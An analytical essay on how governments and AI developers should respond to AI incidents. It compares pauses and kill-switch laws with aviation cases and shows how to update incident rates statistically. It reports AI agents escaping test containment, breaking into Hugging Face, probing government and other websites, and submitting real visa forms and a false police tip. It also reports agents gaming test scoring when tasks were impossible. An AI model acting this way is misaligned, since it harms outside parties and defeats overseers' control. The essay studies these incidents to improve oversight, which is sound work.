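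Once OpenAI had connected its models to the breach, it went further and halted the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then reviewed the paused work item by item and allowed each item to resume only if it could do so safely. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first, which limited the pause's harm to other protections.

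The breach was one reason for these delays. Another was early evidence that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The closer monitoring also uses computing power continuously, and OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% as much as the activity it monitors.

For the most severe alerts, the company also now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The threshold calculation supports this rule because halting one run for a few hours does little harm compared with another breach.

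A smaller incident soon gave some evidence of how fast the new system works. On 20 September an agent in a training task got around its network limits and contacted a public chatbot service. According to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report by 吴 (2026) for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours. In July the agents had worked for more than a week before OpenAI began stopping the tests. Still, two and a half hours is a long time for an agent with internet access. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) refers to a failed kill switch at OpenAI, which might explain the delay.

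OpenAI disclosed that incident on 25 September, along with several from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI may have had a more exact standard internally, but outsiders could not tell from this statement which safeguards it meant, who had to be confident, or when anyone would review the decision. By contrast, an airline could check whether each aircraft met the FAA's conditions for the MAX.

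### What US agencies ask for before a restart

On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on AI test environments.

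The seventh practice is for developers to verify that their containment works, and strengthen it, before agents resume activity. Earlier practices cover collecting and analysing evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the agencies also want developers to reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause.

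OpenAI strengthened its containment on 5 July by closing the holes it knew about, but it didn't do the reconstruction, which would probably have uncovered the messages. The 787 could return to service with the cause of its battery failures unknown because a battery doesn't search for a way out of its box. OpenAI's agents did, and they found new routes. The agencies accordingly tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A developer that doesn't know why its agents tried to get out should therefore demand much more of its containment than Boeing needed from a steel box.

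How much of the agencies' advice applies may depend on how severe the incident is. Each developer is left to set its own severity criteria, because the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. The agencies suggest independent outside auditors, but the developer still decides when to resume, whereas Boeing had to convince the FAA.

For the tests that OpenAI restarted in July, adequate written conditions might have been:

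- Engineers can explain what the agents were doing when the service crashed, and have asked other teams whether they saw anything similar.
- A separate team has tried to reach the internet from the rebuilt environment and failed.
- The monitoring that already covers training runs also covers these tests.
- A named person outside the testing team has approved the restart.
- If the tests are still off after two weeks, that person reviews whether the stop is still worth its cost.

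### A stop order with no published exit

The government's most forceful intervention came before the breach, and no known harm had prompted it. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It kept its other models running.

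The public learned the government's reasons mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In his account, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

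Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass.

This disagreement matters more than how frightening the demonstration looked, because the stopping rule should count only the risk that stopping removes. If attackers could get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable removed very little risk and took a product away from many people. If Fable offered something more, a quick stop was defensible, since others would suffer at least part of the harm from an attack. Outsiders could not settle this because the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

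On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an official evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models but did not say what had changed.

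Lawyers objected to the legal basis as well as the secrecy. Commerce relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, but treating remote use of a model as an export was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One customer with employees in Canada sued. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposed written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set timelines and an appeal. It warned that companies that disclose vulnerabilities and then face a recall may disclose less. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no trusted, standard process for testing such risks and no proportionate remedies for them.

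A real emergency may not leave time for due process beforehand. The FAA doesn't consult before issuing an emergency directive either, but it publishes the danger and what operators must do about it, so people can dispute the directive while the aircraft are on the ground. Commerce could have done the same within days without describing the bypass in detail.

Because the government had not published its reasons for the June order, many people suspected it was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Anthropic was fighting that in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But OpenAI had also delayed a model at the government's request, and a government intent on punishing Anthropic would have been unlikely to relent after 18 days. The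 motive remains unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

After the MAX crashes, American authorities handled safety and punishment separately. The FAA cleared the repaired aircraft in November 2020 on engineering grounds, so airlines could fly it without waiting for the Justice Department's case against Boeing to end. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

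## Finding the cause before choosing the remedy

A temporary restriction gives people time to find out what went wrong before they write a permanent rule. They often skip the investigation because a remedy already seems obvious. That remedy tends to address whatever made the incident memorable, but the cause may be more mundane.

Two tests catch many of these mistakes. In the *prevention test*, the responder asks whether the proposed rule would have prevented the incident, going through the events in order to find a moment when somebody would have had to act differently. A rule can pass this test and still be useless. A ban on evening flights to Buffalo, for example, would have prevented the crash described below and hardly any others. The responder therefore also uses the *shared-cause test*, asking which other failures had the same cause and whether the rule would have prevented those too.

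### The Colgan crash

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The victims' families lobbied for tougher standards, and in 2010 Congress required almost all airline pilots to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed only a commercial certificate, which takes about 250 hours. The rule took effect in 2013, with lower minimums for former military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses.

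Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. The captain had 3,379 and the co-pilot 2,244, according to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes, blamed the captain's reaction to a low-speed warning. When the aircraft slowed too much, a device called a stick shaker rattled the control column. The captain should have pushed the nose down to gain speed, but he pulled it up. The NTSB also named four contributing factors: the pilots had not watched their speed, they had chatted when the rules allowed only talk about the flight, the captain had managed the flight badly, and Colgan had poor procedures for choosing speeds in icy conditions.

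The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash* reported that the captain had done badly in proficiency tests for almost two decades and that Colgan had no formal programme for weak pilots. The NTSB thought the airline should have identified him for remedial training, and that neither pilot had trained enough for an unexpected stall. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) also favour leadership training for new captains. The agency made 24 recommendations to the FAA, according to Flying's *Blame The Pilots*, but did not ask for a minimum number of flight hours.

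The 1,500-hour rule would have affected both pilots' careers, but it isn't clear that it would have prevented the crash. According to Trescott's *Flight 3407 Crash Info*, Colgan hired the captain in 2005, when he had 625 hours. Under the rule, he would have had to find other flying work first. He might have given up, or he might have reached 1,500 hours and joined Colgan with the same weaknesses, which the roughly 2,750 hours he flew after being hired did not fix. The co-pilot held only a commercial certificate, so she would have had to pass a harder exam.

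The shared-cause test gives the families more support. *Initial Pilot Training* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the last six fatal airline accidents in the United States had all involved regional airlines, and that pilot performance was a possible factor in four. Congress was right to worry about pilots at regional airlines, but it could have looked at how these airlines chose, trained and supervised them, which a count of hours measures poorly.

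### What the rule has done

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $1.5 billion and bring $23 million in benefits, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that criticised the rule. US transport officials valued a life at about $9 million in 2013, so preventing the deaths in a crash like Colgan's would be worth about $450 million. The rule would have to prevent more than three such crashes to pay for itself.

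The accident record doesn't settle whether requiring airline co-pilots to have 1,500 flight hours could prevent crashes. In 48 of 50 major American airline accidents between 1991 and 2010, the co-pilot had at least 2,000 hours, but this may only mean that few co-pilots had less. Without the number of flights that inexperienced co-pilots made, nobody can say whether they crashed more often. Training records are somewhat more useful, and they don't support the rule either. New airline pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer tended to need less extra training than those with more.

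Supporters point to how few crashes there have been since the rule took effect, but Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* notes that they have never linked that improvement to the rule with solid data. American passenger airlines had also already gone four and a half years without a fatal crash when the rule took effect.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, opposes any change to the rule. ALPA (2026) credits the families and the union with the rest of the 2010 law as well as the rule. The law also brought better pilot records, training in recovering from stalls and other upsets, and stricter limits on duty time. Several of these changes match what the investigators found, so the law as a whole does better on the prevention test than its most famous provision. The Air Current, an aviation news service, suggests that the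 rule may also have helped safety indirectly, by giving pilots more power to push back against their employers. That is plausible because pilots are harder to replace when they are scarce, but Congress heard a different argument for the rule.

The rule has also been hard to loosen. Republic, a regional airline, needed better evidence to relax it than Congress had needed to impose it. In 2022 Republic asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots can. The FAA refused for lack of evidence that the training was equivalent, according to AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025).

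### Investigators who don't make the rules

American aviation splits the response to accidents between two agencies. The NTSB finds the cause and recommends changes without having to weigh their cost. The FAA weighs the cost and decides whether to adopt them.

The split keeps the FAA from being the final judge of its own work. The FAA oversees airline training, so it would have had an interest in finding that training played no part in the crash. An investigator who also had to pay for the remedy might hesitate to name a cause that is expensive to fix, and the split avoids that too. Federal law bars the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can write frankly without deciding the case for either side.

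Finding the cause first takes time. The NTSB took a year to report on Colgan, and its chair, Deborah Hersman, complained that the FAA often failed to act on its recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. Airlines did not have to provide the new stall training until 2019, and the FAA did not finish its rule for a shared database of pilot records until 2021, although Congress had asked for both in 2010. The hours requirement moved faster because Congress could write a number into the law, while a training programme has to be designed. The American Action Forum accuses Congress of bypassing both agencies. The families' reluctance to wait is understandable, given how slowly the better remedies arrived.

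### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, and formally introduced it a day later. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the breach public, so it can't have been designed as a response.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to keep the ability to shut those systems down and report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, and fine a company as much as $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and go to court within 60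 days. This is a clearer way to challenge an order than Anthropic had in June, but the bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

As a response to the July breach, the bill fails the prevention test in several ways:

- A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The breach began inside a structured test. A lawyer might argue that the models left the test when they reached Hugging Face, but the bill does not say so.
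- The bill covers systems that a company makes available to others. OpenAI (2026) found that a model it used only internally had primarily driven the attack.
- OpenAI could already stop its tests. On 27 June its staff saw an alert and decided not to.
- If the bill had covered tests, and if the June alert had started the 15-day clock, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

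The sponsors see the breach as one example of a wider danger. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office pointed out that no law requires developers to be able to intervene when a powerful system misbehaves, and cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. The office also said the bill addressed the problems behind both the July breach and the June order against Anthropic. But the bill suits the June case no better than the July breach, because officials in June were worried about what attackers might do with Anthropic's models, and the bill's emergency power applies only once a covered incident has occurred.

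In August Lieu argued that further hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), also from his office. The hacks that Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed also took place during tests, so the bill would probably exclude them. The bill excludes tests because researchers often deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company shouldn't have to report every time they succeed. The bill could avoid that problem and still cover what happened in July by exempting only events that stay inside the test environment.

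Klonick objects to the bill's premise because she blames the breach on badly built containment, not on a machine too powerful to control. "Congress should regulate the door," she wrote. She also worries that a poor remedy will be hard to replace. Her example is the cookie notices on websites, which survive even though people know they achieve little, because agreeing on a replacement is harder than writing a rule from scratch. The FAA's answer to Republic suggests she is right about this.

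Her account of the cause is less well supported. In a blog post, onyxdigital (2026) compared six incidents that four organisations disclosed between 16 July and 5 August, and found that a model had defeated a security control that was working as designed in only one. That was presumably the Hugging Face breach, where the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. The other five are better described as people leaving systems unsecured.

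### What the July incidents had in common

Four of the six incidents involved the same contractor, Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a "misunderstanding" between Irregular and Anthropic had left test machines open to the internet while the models were told that they had no access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in another test, engineers chose a fictional company as the target without realising that a real website had the same name. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they targeted the real site. A rule that contractors must check their fictional names would have prevented that incident but done little about the rest. An outside check, before every test, of whether the environment can reach the internet would have helped with most of them.

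The models' behaviour is also a shared cause. Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that similar conduct by models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Better containment would reduce the harm from this behaviour but would not stop the behaviour itself.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the shared weakness is that nobody outside the companies oversees how they use their most advanced models internally. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she notes that official safety tests focus on release dates, although a model can do damage long before then. She proposes running those tests on each company's best internal models every quarter. Later, regulators might work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks.

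Toner is right about where to look, since all of these incidents happened out of public view. But the quarterly tests would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during a test. More tests with reduced safeguards would also create more chances for an escape unless somebody checked the containment first. Resident examiners might have done better, because an examiner who talked to several teams could have told the people restarting the tests in July what another team had seen in May.

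### When an incident reveals a different weakness

Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule and the kill switch can rightly reply that an incident may reveal a weakness that did not cause it, and that the weakness should still be fixed. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded after a fire in 2013, and storing so much ammonium nitrate near a school was dangerous regardless of how the fire started. For AI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, cites evidence from outside the July breach, namely tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every leading model cheated or tried to.

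This reply changes what the supporters have to prove. They can't count the incident's damage among the losses their rule would prevent, and they need separate evidence that the weakness is serious and that the rule would reduce it. In the case of the 1,500-hour rule, the accidents at regional airlines were evidence of a real weakness, but nobody has shown that more hours reduce it.

The July breach, which the sponsors cite, is weak evidence that the bill's kill switch is needed, because OpenAI could already stop its tests. The incident of 20 September is better evidence, because staff took two and a half hours to end the run and a kill switch may have failed. That agent was doing a training task, so the bill's exclusion for tests might not apply.

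### Who investigates AI incidents

No agency does the NTSB's job for AI. AI companies, which have the records and the expertise, conduct most investigations themselves. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards or acted without permission, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026). A company investigating itself has the conflict of interest that the aviation split was meant to avoid. The public also has little information for checking the company's findings, since state laws require companies to report little more than the date and a short summary of an incident, as Arnold and Llerena point out. They want governments to have the power to investigate.

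OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about their terms. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about the draft, but they stand by their conclusions.

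Their work still changed the explanation of the breach. OpenAI had first said that its models were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. One obvious precaution is to check that a task can be done before giving it to a persistent agent. A kill switch or a stronger sandbox would not catch an impossible task.

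A test in October suggests that the problem is wider. Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents reached no private data.

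Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, though no law required them to. Trajectory admitted that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each side was candid because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

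Some investigators look into incidents without being asked. *Incident Investigations*, by Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, covers agents that leave traces on public websites. In one case its volunteers could not identify the model or who was running it, which shows how little an outsider can learn without the company's records.

Governments can demand those records. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first requests under the AI Act in October. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which it allegedly lost control of its models, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). A lawsuit may reveal facts that a voluntary report omitted, but it also gives the company reason to admit as little as possible while the case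 lasts.

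## Working out how far one incident should change the estimate

An investigation can explain why an incident happened without showing how likely another one is. The responder needs to know both, because the chance of a repeat affects whether to stop a system and how valuable a permanent rule would be. One incident should change the estimate of that chance a lot when there is little earlier experience, and hardly at all when there is plenty. A standard formula gives the size of the change.

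### Updating a rate

The *gamma-Poisson model* starts from the idea that incidents arrive at random, at a true rate that nobody knows. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for that rate, in incidents per unit of exposure. A unit might be a thousand flights or a million requests. Over E units a system will have λ × E incidents on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular number, y:

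chance of y incidents = (λE)^y × e^(−λE) ÷ y!

Here e is about 2.718, and y! means y × (y − 1) × … × 1.

Two more numbers describe what the responder already knows about λ: a is the number of past incidents, and b is the exposure during which they happened. The best estimate of the rate is a ÷ b. (Strictly, a and b define a gamma distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the possible values of λ and gets narrower as the record grows.) When y more incidents happen in E more units, the responder adds them to the record:

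new estimate = (a + y) ÷ (b + E)

Suppose a system has had 10 incidents in 1,000 units, a rate of 0.01, and then has one more in the next 100 units. The new estimate is 11 ÷ 1,100, which is still 0.01 because the old rate predicted one incident in 100 units.

A new system might have a record worth half an incident in 100 units, a rate of 0.005. (The half is possible because a can include a judgement based on similar systems.) One incident in the next 10 units raises the estimate to 1.5 ÷ 110, or about 0.0136, nearly three times the old estimate. This is partly because the incident came sooner than the older system's did. But if the older system had also had its incident within 10 units, its rate would have risen by only 9%, to 0.0109.

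The table shows the same effect for four systems that each start with an estimated rate of 0.005 and have one incident in the next 10 units.

| Past record | New estimate | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 incidents in 20 units | 0.0367 | 7.3 times |
| 0.5 in 100 | 0.0136 | 2.7 times |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.0059 | 1.2 times |
| 50 in 10,000 | 0.0051 | 1.02 times |

A strong reaction can therefore be right for a new technology and wrong for a mature one, even if the two incidents look identical. A responder who isn't sure how much weight to give the past record can repeat the calculation with several values of a and b. If the decision stays the same, the choice of values doesn't matter.

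### How much of the past still counts

A long record may be out of date. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, applied several methods to the same data and got very different answers. They counted Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down, which gave a total of ten core meltdowns in roughly 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

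If the rate of meltdowns is constant, Fukushima raised the estimate by about 8%, from one in 1,620 reactor-years to one in 1,500. The gamma-Poisson formula gave 7% or 8%, depending on which official study the starting values came from. But most meltdowns happened in the early decades of nuclear power, and when Escobar Rangel and Lévêque allowed for a steady trend, they found that the rate had fallen by about 11% a year. Because that trend made the estimate before Fukushima much lower, the accident more than tripled it, to about one in 31,000 reactor-years.

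Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer a method that lets the meltdown rate change over time and gives recent years more weight. The abstract of their paper reports that Fukushima raised the estimated rate tenfold under this method, but their slides, *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, put the new estimate at 44 times the old one, or about one meltdown per 513 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's 433 reactors would have had about eight core meltdowns in the next ten years. They had none, although the method would also have lowered its estimate after each year without a meltdown. Even the estimate that assumed a constant rate implied about three, so the downward trend in the rate was probably real.

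A simple way to discount an old record is to multiply both a and b by the same fraction. The estimated rate stays the same, but the responder becomes less sure of it. If only 5% of a record of 10 incidents in 1,000 units still applies, it becomes 0.5 in 50, and one incident in the next 10 units raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.025. AI developers replace their models every few months, so discounting matters more for them than for airlines. A year of safe operation is some evidence about the next model, but weaker evidence if the new model can work alone for days and the old one could not.

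Public debate can also go wrong over simpler points, such as mistaking an expected number of accidents for a probability. Soon after Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by 143 European reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.22. They concluded that an accident in Europe was a certainty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque objected that a probability can't be greater than one. The figure is the expected number of accidents, which under a Poisson distribution gives a 71% chance of at least one. Counting Fukushima as a single event halves the expected number and lowers the chance to 46%.

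### Small accidents as warnings

The amount of damage is a poor guide to how much an incident should change the estimate. In the early 1980s, researchers proposed measuring the social cost of an accident by raising the number of people it killed to some power. With a power of 2, one accident that killed 100 people would count as much as 10,000 accidents that killed one person each. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based on deaths alone is adequate, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. An accident that kills nobody can matter a great deal if it leads people to expect more and worse accidents.

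The formula can be used to estimate how much one incident should raise expected losses. Suppose a company expects 1,000 units of use next year and an average incident costs $100,000. For the new system above, one incident raises the expected number of incidents next year from 5 to about 13.6, so the expected loss rises by about $860,000, even if the incident itself cost nothing. For the older system, the same incident adds about $90,000. Slovic and his colleagues were describing how people judge future danger, and those judgments may be wrong, so the calculation also helps check whether the alarm is justified.

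Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 are a good test because the direct harm was close to zero. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described models that had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

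Two cases drew most of the attention. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model in testing sent the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but Hoefer explains that the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. In the other case, researchers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records listed the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police.

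Anthropic can learn two things from the cases. First, its models may use a real system when a practice one is broken. The company calls this "persistence", and it would be more dangerous if the practice system handled payments or hospital orders. Second, nobody noticed the models' actions for months. Anthropic found the police tip in late September, more than two months after the model sent it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. People would probably have discovered a more harmful action sooner, because victims complain, but Anthropic can't rely on victims to monitor its tests.

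The 20 visa applications should not count as 20 incidents because they seem to have had one cause, just as one tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima. For the new system above, 20 separate incidents in 10 units would raise the estimated rate 37-fold, while one would nearly triple it. The second figure is much closer to what Anthropic learned about how often its models do this kind of thing, although the repeats show that nothing stopped the model after the first application.

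Anthropic responded by changing its training and, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. That keeps tests from reaching the public, but some of the disclosed cases came from the company's everyday internal use of Claude, which the cut does not cover. The White House told all AI companies that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalty for failing to do so. This was a fairly proportionate response to two harmless episodes, since a duty to report is a light burden compared with a ban and produces the information that everyone lacked.

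### More incidents or more reporting

The number of reported incidents equals the true number times the share that somebody detects and reports. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and that share rises from 5% to 50%, the reported count goes from 50 to 500 while the danger stays the same. A responder who saw only the counts would think the systems had become ten times as dangerous.

This is the main difficulty with the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing in September. In *Scoop*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) took the number as a sign that the problem was far bigger than the public knew. But her own reporting gives reasons for caution. Some episodes came from exercises in which researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. The total included failed attempts, and most episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Companies also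 run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and misbehavior in 5% of 500,000 runs would produce 25,000 episodes.

The count shows that this behaviour is not a one-off, and it gives investigators plenty of material. But both companies began searching much harder after July, so the count does not show that the rate is rising. Comparing two periods or two companies requires the number of runs, the definition of an episode and some measure of how hard people looked.

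*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests where Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It missed a batch of transcripts, and staff came across a fourth case in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

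Searching about 3,400 times as many transcripts added no severe case, which is good evidence that few severe cases had gone undetected, at least of the kind the search could recognise. But dividing four cases by 481 million transcripts would make the models look far too safe, because an automated first pass flagged only 9.2 million for closer review, and in most of the rest the model probably had no way to reach anyone. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, is a fairer figure for those tests.

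The rate can be much higher in other conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from 11% to 35%. It would not make sense to combine this test with the other one into a single "rate of AI incidents".

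Counts of incidents reported in the press are even harder to interpret. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database's count of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. Over the same years, far more people used AI and far more journalists wrote about it. Cebrian and colleagues extended the series to 2030 to show how regulators might be overwhelmed, but the projected count does not measure how dangerous AI will be.

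In a simulation of regulators who couldn't handle every report, those who took the most serious reports first dealt better with large dangers but could neglect widespread problems that ordinary users reported. Users whose reports go nowhere may then stop sending them, so the problem seems to shrink. The simulation depends on assumed numbers, such as 25 reports a month from the public and 5 from experts, and it shows only that this could happen. Still, it is a good reason to be suspicious when one kind of report stops coming in.

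Organisations can estimate the share of incidents they detect by planting known incidents in their logs and counting how many the monitors catch. If they have a new detector, they can also run it over last year's logs, so that both years get the same scrutiny. Another way to estimate the share is to have two teams search separately. If one finds 40 incidents, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team caught half of what the first team found. If it also caught half of all incidents, there are about 100 in total (40 × 50 ÷ 20). The true total is higher if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of incident.

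### Reacting to noise

Even with steady reporting, monthly incident counts go up and down by chance, and responding to each change makes things worse. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter a little each time. One rule is to leave the funnel alone. Another, which sounds more responsible, is to correct fully for every miss, so that if a marble lands three centimetres to the left of the target, the funnel moves three centimetres to the right.

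Suppose the funnel starts directly above the target and successive drops add random errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, each with a mean of zero and a variance of σ² (a measure of spread, equal to the average squared distance from the mean).

1. The first marble lands at e₁, so the operator moves the funnel to −e₁.
2. The second lands at e₂ − e₁. The operator moves the funnel by the opposite of that amount, from −e₁ to −e₂.
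3. The third lands at e₃ − e₂, and every later marble lands at its own error minus the previous one.

The errors are independent, so their variances, each σ², add up to 2σ². Correcting fully for each miss therefore doubles the variance and makes the typical miss about 41% larger. A company does much the same if it tightens a content filter after every bad month and loosens it after every quiet one.

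Correction does help when the aim is really off. If the funnel starts at a distance m from the target, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of m² + σ², and full correction gives 2σ², so full correction is better when m is larger than σ. Partial correction is often better than either. Moving the funnel a fifth of the way after each drop raises the variance by only 11%, and it removes about 90% of a real offset in ten drops. The gamma-Poisson formula also makes a partial correction, moving the old estimate towards the latest rate by the fraction E ÷ (b + E), which is small when the record is long.

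Deming's mentor Walter Shewhart invented the *control chart* to tell real change from noise. Suppose a company averages 4 incidents a month. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, which is 2 here, and the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean, or 10. If the underlying rate stays the same, the count will exceed 10 in about one month in 350. It will reach 7 or more in about one month in nine, so a jump from 3 to 7 is no reason for a new policy.

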